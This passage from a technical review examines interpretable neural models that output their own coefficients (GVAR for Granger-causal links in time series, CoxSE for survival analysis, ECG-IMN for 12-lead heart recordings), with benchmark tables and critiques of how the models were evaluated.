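4. Keep the cut-off with the best agreement, ignoring trivial answers such as "no links" and "all possible links", on which the two models would always agree.

Winkler and colleagues had proved that time reversal works for linear processes of this kind. For nonlinear ones it is a heuristic.

### Results on simulated data with known links

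The table gives balanced accuracy, which averages the share of real links that a method finds and the share of absent links that it leaves out. A method that reports every link, or none, scores 0.5. Lorenz 96 is a simplified model of the atmosphere in which each of 20 variables depends on its neighbours, and a larger forcing constant $F$ makes it more chaotic. The brain data are simulated scans of 15 regions at 200 time points. cMLP and TCDF are other neural methods for finding Granger-causal links.

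| Simulated data | Linear autoregression | cMLP | TCDF | GVAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lorenz 96, $F = 10$ | 0.838 | 0.956 | 0.709 | 0.982 |
| Lorenz 96, $F = 40$ | 0.585 | 0.805 | 0.597 | 0.885 |
| Brain activity | 0.513 | 0.614 | 0.728 | 0.652 |
| Predators and prey | 0.635 | 0.834 | 0.500 | 0.961 |

GVAR did very well on the predator-prey data, so training mostly avoided the version that hides the predators' influence. It did much worse on the brain data. Another neural method, eSRU, matched its score of 0.886 on the more chaotic Lorenz data.

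The coefficients should also show whether an influence is positive or negative. Prey increase the number of predators, and predators reduce the number of prey. GVAR's balanced accuracy was 0.932 for positive links and 0.999 for negative ones, compared with 0.845 and 0.781 for the linear model. This is good evidence that the signs of GVAR's coefficients are meaningful in this system. Marcinkevičs and Vogt did not score the size of the coefficients, although the equations determine how strongly each predator affects the prey at every moment.

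The scores are probably too optimistic for real use, because Marcinkevičs and Vogt chose every method's settings, including the penalty weights, to best match the true links, which someone studying real brain scans doesn't have. Forecast accuracy is a poor substitute for the true links when choosing settings. On Lorenz 96 with $F = 10$, GVAR identified the links far better than the linear model, even though its typical forecast error was higher (0.572 compared with 0.378).

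### Tests of GVAR by other researchers

Two later papers tested GVAR on more data with known links, each as a competitor to a new method of its own. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *A Gradient-based Causal Discovery Framework with Applications to Complex Industrial Processes*, took GVAR's settings from earlier work. Bi, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *UnCLe*, tuned every method to get the best score. Both use AUROC to measure how well a method ranks the possible links, and guessing scores 0.5:

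| Data | Tested by | Series | Time points | GVAR | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lorenz 96, $F = 40$ | Liu and colleagues | 40 | 1,000 | 0.975 | 0.997 |
| Lorenz 96, $F = 40$ | Bi and colleagues | 100 | 500 | 0.558 | 0.922 |
| Simulated share portfolios | Bi and colleagues | 20 or 40 | 4,000 | 0.999 | 0.987 |
| Simulated gene networks | Liu and colleagues | 100 | 210 | 0.55–0.66 | 0.63–0.78 |
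| Realistic medical data | Liu and colleagues | 40 | 19,200 | 0.688 | 0.919 |
| Realistic traffic data | Liu and colleagues | 40 | 19,200 | 0.536 | 0.773 |

GVAR's performance ranges from almost perfect to little better than guessing. With 100 series, each of its networks must output 10,000 coefficients, so a few hundred time points are probably not enough. But GVAR also did badly on the traffic data, which had 19,200 time points, so a lack of data can't be the only reason for its poor results.

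Liu and colleagues also tested GVAR and their own method on three industrial processes with reference networks of links. For a distillation process with 8 variables, 61% of the links that GVAR reported were correct, compared with 85% for their method. The figures were 27% and 40% for a food factory with 17 sensors, and 2% and 35% for a chemical plant with 31 variables.

The most revealing test concerns the changing coefficients themselves. Bi and colleagues generated two series in which the stronger influence switches direction every 400 steps:

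| Steps | Influence of $Y$ on $X$ | Influence of $X$ on $Y$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1–400, 801–1,200, 1,601–2,000 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 401–800, 1,201–1,600 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

GVAR's coefficients varied over time, but it always showed the same series as dominant. This is probably because the coefficients depend only on recent values, and similar values occur before and after a switch, so they give the network almost no information about which rule applies. The average influences over all 2,000 steps are 0.56 and 0.34, so a model that blends the two rules would show $Y$ as dominant throughout. GVAR can represent an influence that varies with the state of the system, as with predators and prey, but not one that changes for outside reasons. A user who sees the coefficients change could easily mistake the first kind of change for the second.

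The same problem appeared in a test with eight series, where the links between two pairs reversed direction every 500 steps. GVAR had an AUROC of 0.723, while the best possible fixed set of links would have scored 0.905. Without the reversals, GVAR scored 0.956.

UnCLe, a method by Bi and colleagues, handled the switches well. It scrambles one series at a time and measures how much worse the forecasts of the others become at each step. They also applied it to recordings of a person jumping, where the true influences between joints are unknown. They found its results easier to interpret than GVAR's, with the arms prominent during the crouch and the legs during the flight. However, UnCLe missed 62.0% of the connections between neighbouring joints, about the same as GVAR's 62.2%. A third method, whose results they had also found hard to interpret, missed only 60.0%. These connections are an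 imperfect standard, since distant joints also influence each other, but the percentages don't support the impression that UnCLe's results were more accurate.

### A survival model with coefficients for each patient

The hazard is the rate at which an event such as death occurs at a given moment among people who have not yet experienced it. The Cox model, the standard model for such data, multiplies a baseline hazard that is the same for everyone by a factor that depends on the patient:

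$$h(t, x) = h_0(t)\, e^{w_1x_1 + \dots + w_px_p}$$

If smoking has a coefficient of 0.5, it multiplies the hazard by $e^{0.5}$, or about 1.65, for every patient. CoxSE replaces each fixed $w_i$ with a coefficient $w_i(x)$ that a network computes from all the patient's characteristics, so the effect of smoking can depend on age. Training uses the original gradient penalty and an L1 penalty on the coefficients.

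The main part of the loss is the same as in the Cox model. Each time someone dies, it compares that person's predicted risk with the risks of everyone still under observation. This lets the model learn from patients who were alive when the study ended. Because this part of the loss depends only on comparisons, adding the same constant to everyone's log risk (the exponent in the formula) doesn't change it.

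Alabdallah and colleagues created three datasets of 50,000 artificial patients, using these formulas for the log risk:

- Linear: $0.44x_0 + 0.66x_1 + 0.88x_2$
- Squares: $3x_0^2 + 2x_1^2 + x_2^2$
- Squares with interaction: $3x_0^2 + 2x_1^2 + x_2^2 + 3x_0x_1$

They added two real datasets. FLCHAIN, from a study of whether a blood test predicts survival, has 7,874 people, and SEER has 458,117 American cancer cases. The table shows the C-index, the percentage of comparable pairs in which the person with the earlier event had the higher predicted risk. Guessing gives a C-index of 50.

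| | Cox model | DeepSurv | CoxNAM | CoxSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 67.67 | 67.68 | 67.67 | 67.68 |
| Squares | 50.07 | 75.30 | 75.30 | 75.29 |
| Squares with interaction | 50.01 | 77.92 | 70.84 | 77.93 |
| FLCHAIN | 78.33 | 78.45 | 78.59 | 78.57 |
| SEER | 80.05 | 84.35 | 83.86 | 84.37 |

CoxSE matched DeepSurv, a neural Cox model that gives no explanation of its own, on every dataset. CoxNAM gives each characteristic its own small network, so it can't represent interactions and was less accurate where they mattered. The ordinary Cox model did no better than guessing on the formula with squares, but a statistician who added columns for the squares and the product could fit both formulas exactly. On the real data, CoxSE scored 4.3 points higher than the Cox model for the cancer patients but only 0.2 higher for FLCHAIN, where a single list of coefficients would be nearly as accurate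 and much easier to check.

### Checking CoxSE against its formulas

For the artificial patients, Alabdallah and colleagues averaged the absolute size of each feature's explanation and compared the averages with the formula. CoxSE ranked the features correctly on all three datasets. CoxNAM ranked them wrongly on the linear data, although its C-index was the same as the other models'.

Alabdallah and colleagues attribute the difference to CoxSE's penalties. Another possible reason is that a network in CoxNAM can add a constant to its contribution without affecting the loss, and a large constant makes an unimportant feature look important. CoxSE multiplies each coefficient by its feature, so a feature with a value of zero always contributes zero.

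The check is also too coarse to show whether CoxSE's coefficients are correct slopes. For the squares, the slopes are $6x_0$, $4x_1$ and $2x_2$. But CoxSE has no intercept, so its contributions must add up to the log risk. The simplest coefficients that do this are half the slopes: $3x_0$, $2x_1$ and $x_2$. If the three features have similar distributions, both sets give averages in the ratio 3:2:1, so both would pass. But they give different estimates of how changing a feature affects the risk. If a patient's $x_0$ rises from 1 to 1.1, the log risk increases by 0.63. The slope gives an estimate of 0.6, and the simplest coefficient gives 0.3.

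The tuned settings suggest that the gradient penalty had little effect here. Its weight was 0.5 on the linear data but only 0.000003 on the squares, where a model without an intercept can't reproduce the formula if its coefficients are exact slopes. On the two real datasets, it was 0.00004 and 0.00001. Alabdallah and colleagues found CoxSE's explanations more stable than those of CoxNAM or DeepSurv with SHAP, and credit the gradient penalty for this. But the CoxSE networks for the real data also had only four units per layer, which by itself limits how quickly the coefficients can change.

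They also tested the models on simulated patients with ten features, only two of which affected the risk. On medium-sized datasets, CoxSE assigned more of the risk to the eight irrelevant features than CoxNAM did, probably because each of its coefficients depends on all ten features. A hybrid of the two designs, in which each coefficient depends only on its own feature, did best.

There is no formula to compare with for the real patients, so Alabdallah and colleagues tested whether each model's explanations ranked the features in the same order as SHAP did for that model. CoxSE agreed with SHAP much more closely than CoxNAM did. This is some evidence that CoxSE's coefficients describe the model well, but it can't show that the model has learned what affects survival. The comparison may also have been unfair to CoxNAM. SHAP measures contributions relative to an average, and Alabdallah and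 colleagues describe adjusting the contributions of CoxSE and the hybrid in this way, but not those of CoxNAM.

### A linear model for every heartbeat recording

ECG-IMN applies IMN, the design in which a network generates a new linear model for each input, to ten-second heart recordings from 12 leads. Each lead measures the heart's electrical activity from a different angle. At 100 readings per second per lead, a recording has 12,000 features, and at 500 it has 60,000. A convolutional network compresses the recording, and a decoder expands the result into a map with one coefficient per reading. To compute the score, the model multiplies each voltage by its coefficient, adds the results, and then adds a bias that also changes with the recording.

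There are two variants:

- The single-linear variant has one map. Positive contributions count towards the disease and negative ones towards a normal heart.
- The categorical variant has a separate map for each class, so a section of the recording can support both. To see why the model preferred one class, a user has to compare the two maps.

Thambawita and colleagues used PTB-XL, a public collection of 21,837 recordings from 18,885 patients. They trained models to distinguish normal recordings from each of four groups of heart problems, leaving out recordings with both labels or neither. These are the AUROC values at 100 readings per second:

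| Normal compared with | Ordinary network | Single-linear | Categorical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conduction disturbance | 0.973 | 0.970 | 0.965 |
| Hypertrophy (thickened heart muscle) | 0.937 | 0.932 | 0.928 |
| Myocardial infarction (heart attack) | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.959 |
| ST/T changes | 0.979 | 0.976 | 0.975 |

The ordinary network was slightly better every time, and even small gaps can matter in a clinic. The single-linear model missed 15.8% of the infarctions, compared with 12.9% for the ordinary network. At 500 readings per second, all the models had lower AUROC values, and the gaps were somewhat larger.

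The loss has no gradient penalty, and its L1 penalty covers the coefficients but not the bias. A model could therefore set every coefficient to zero, put its whole prediction into the bias and incur no penalty. Plain IMN moved almost everything into its intercept on simulated data, even when the intercept was penalised. There is no direct evidence that ECG-IMN does this. A version without the decoder scored only about 0.51, which suggests that its bias, at least, had not learned to classify. Still, a doctor would need to see the size of the bias next to the map to know how much of the score the map explains.

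Raw maps are noisy, so Thambawita and colleagues add up the contributions within short windows, which cancels out rapid fluctuations and keeps sustained patterns. They suggest half a second as a typical window length, but that covers most of the electrical activity of one heartbeat. A doctor could see which lead and which beat mattered, but not whether the evidence was in the ST segment or the T wave, which can point to different problems. A shorter window would separate the two but bring back some of the noise.

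Thambawita and colleagues assessed the maps in two ways, neither of which checked them against a known answer. First, they showed the maps for one recording beside heat maps from Grad-CAM. The models behind these maps gave infarction probabilities of 0.945 (single-linear), 0.741 (categorical) and 0.556 (the network that Grad-CAM explained), so the maps explain quite different predictions. Second, they built a web page that marks the most influential sections, shows the doctor's report for comparison and lets a user remove a section to see how the probability changes. If the page keeps the original coefficients when it removes a section, the change only repeats the contribution already on the map.

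They conclude that the predictions rely on "localized, clinically meaningful ECG features", but so far the only support for this is that the maps look plausible. They leave a comparison with regions marked by experts to future work. That comparison would be useful for checking whether the maps highlight what cardiologists look at, but it would not show what the model depends on. A more direct test would be to add an artificial ST elevation to one lead of a normal recording, run the whole model again and check whether the score changes and the map changes where the elevation was added.
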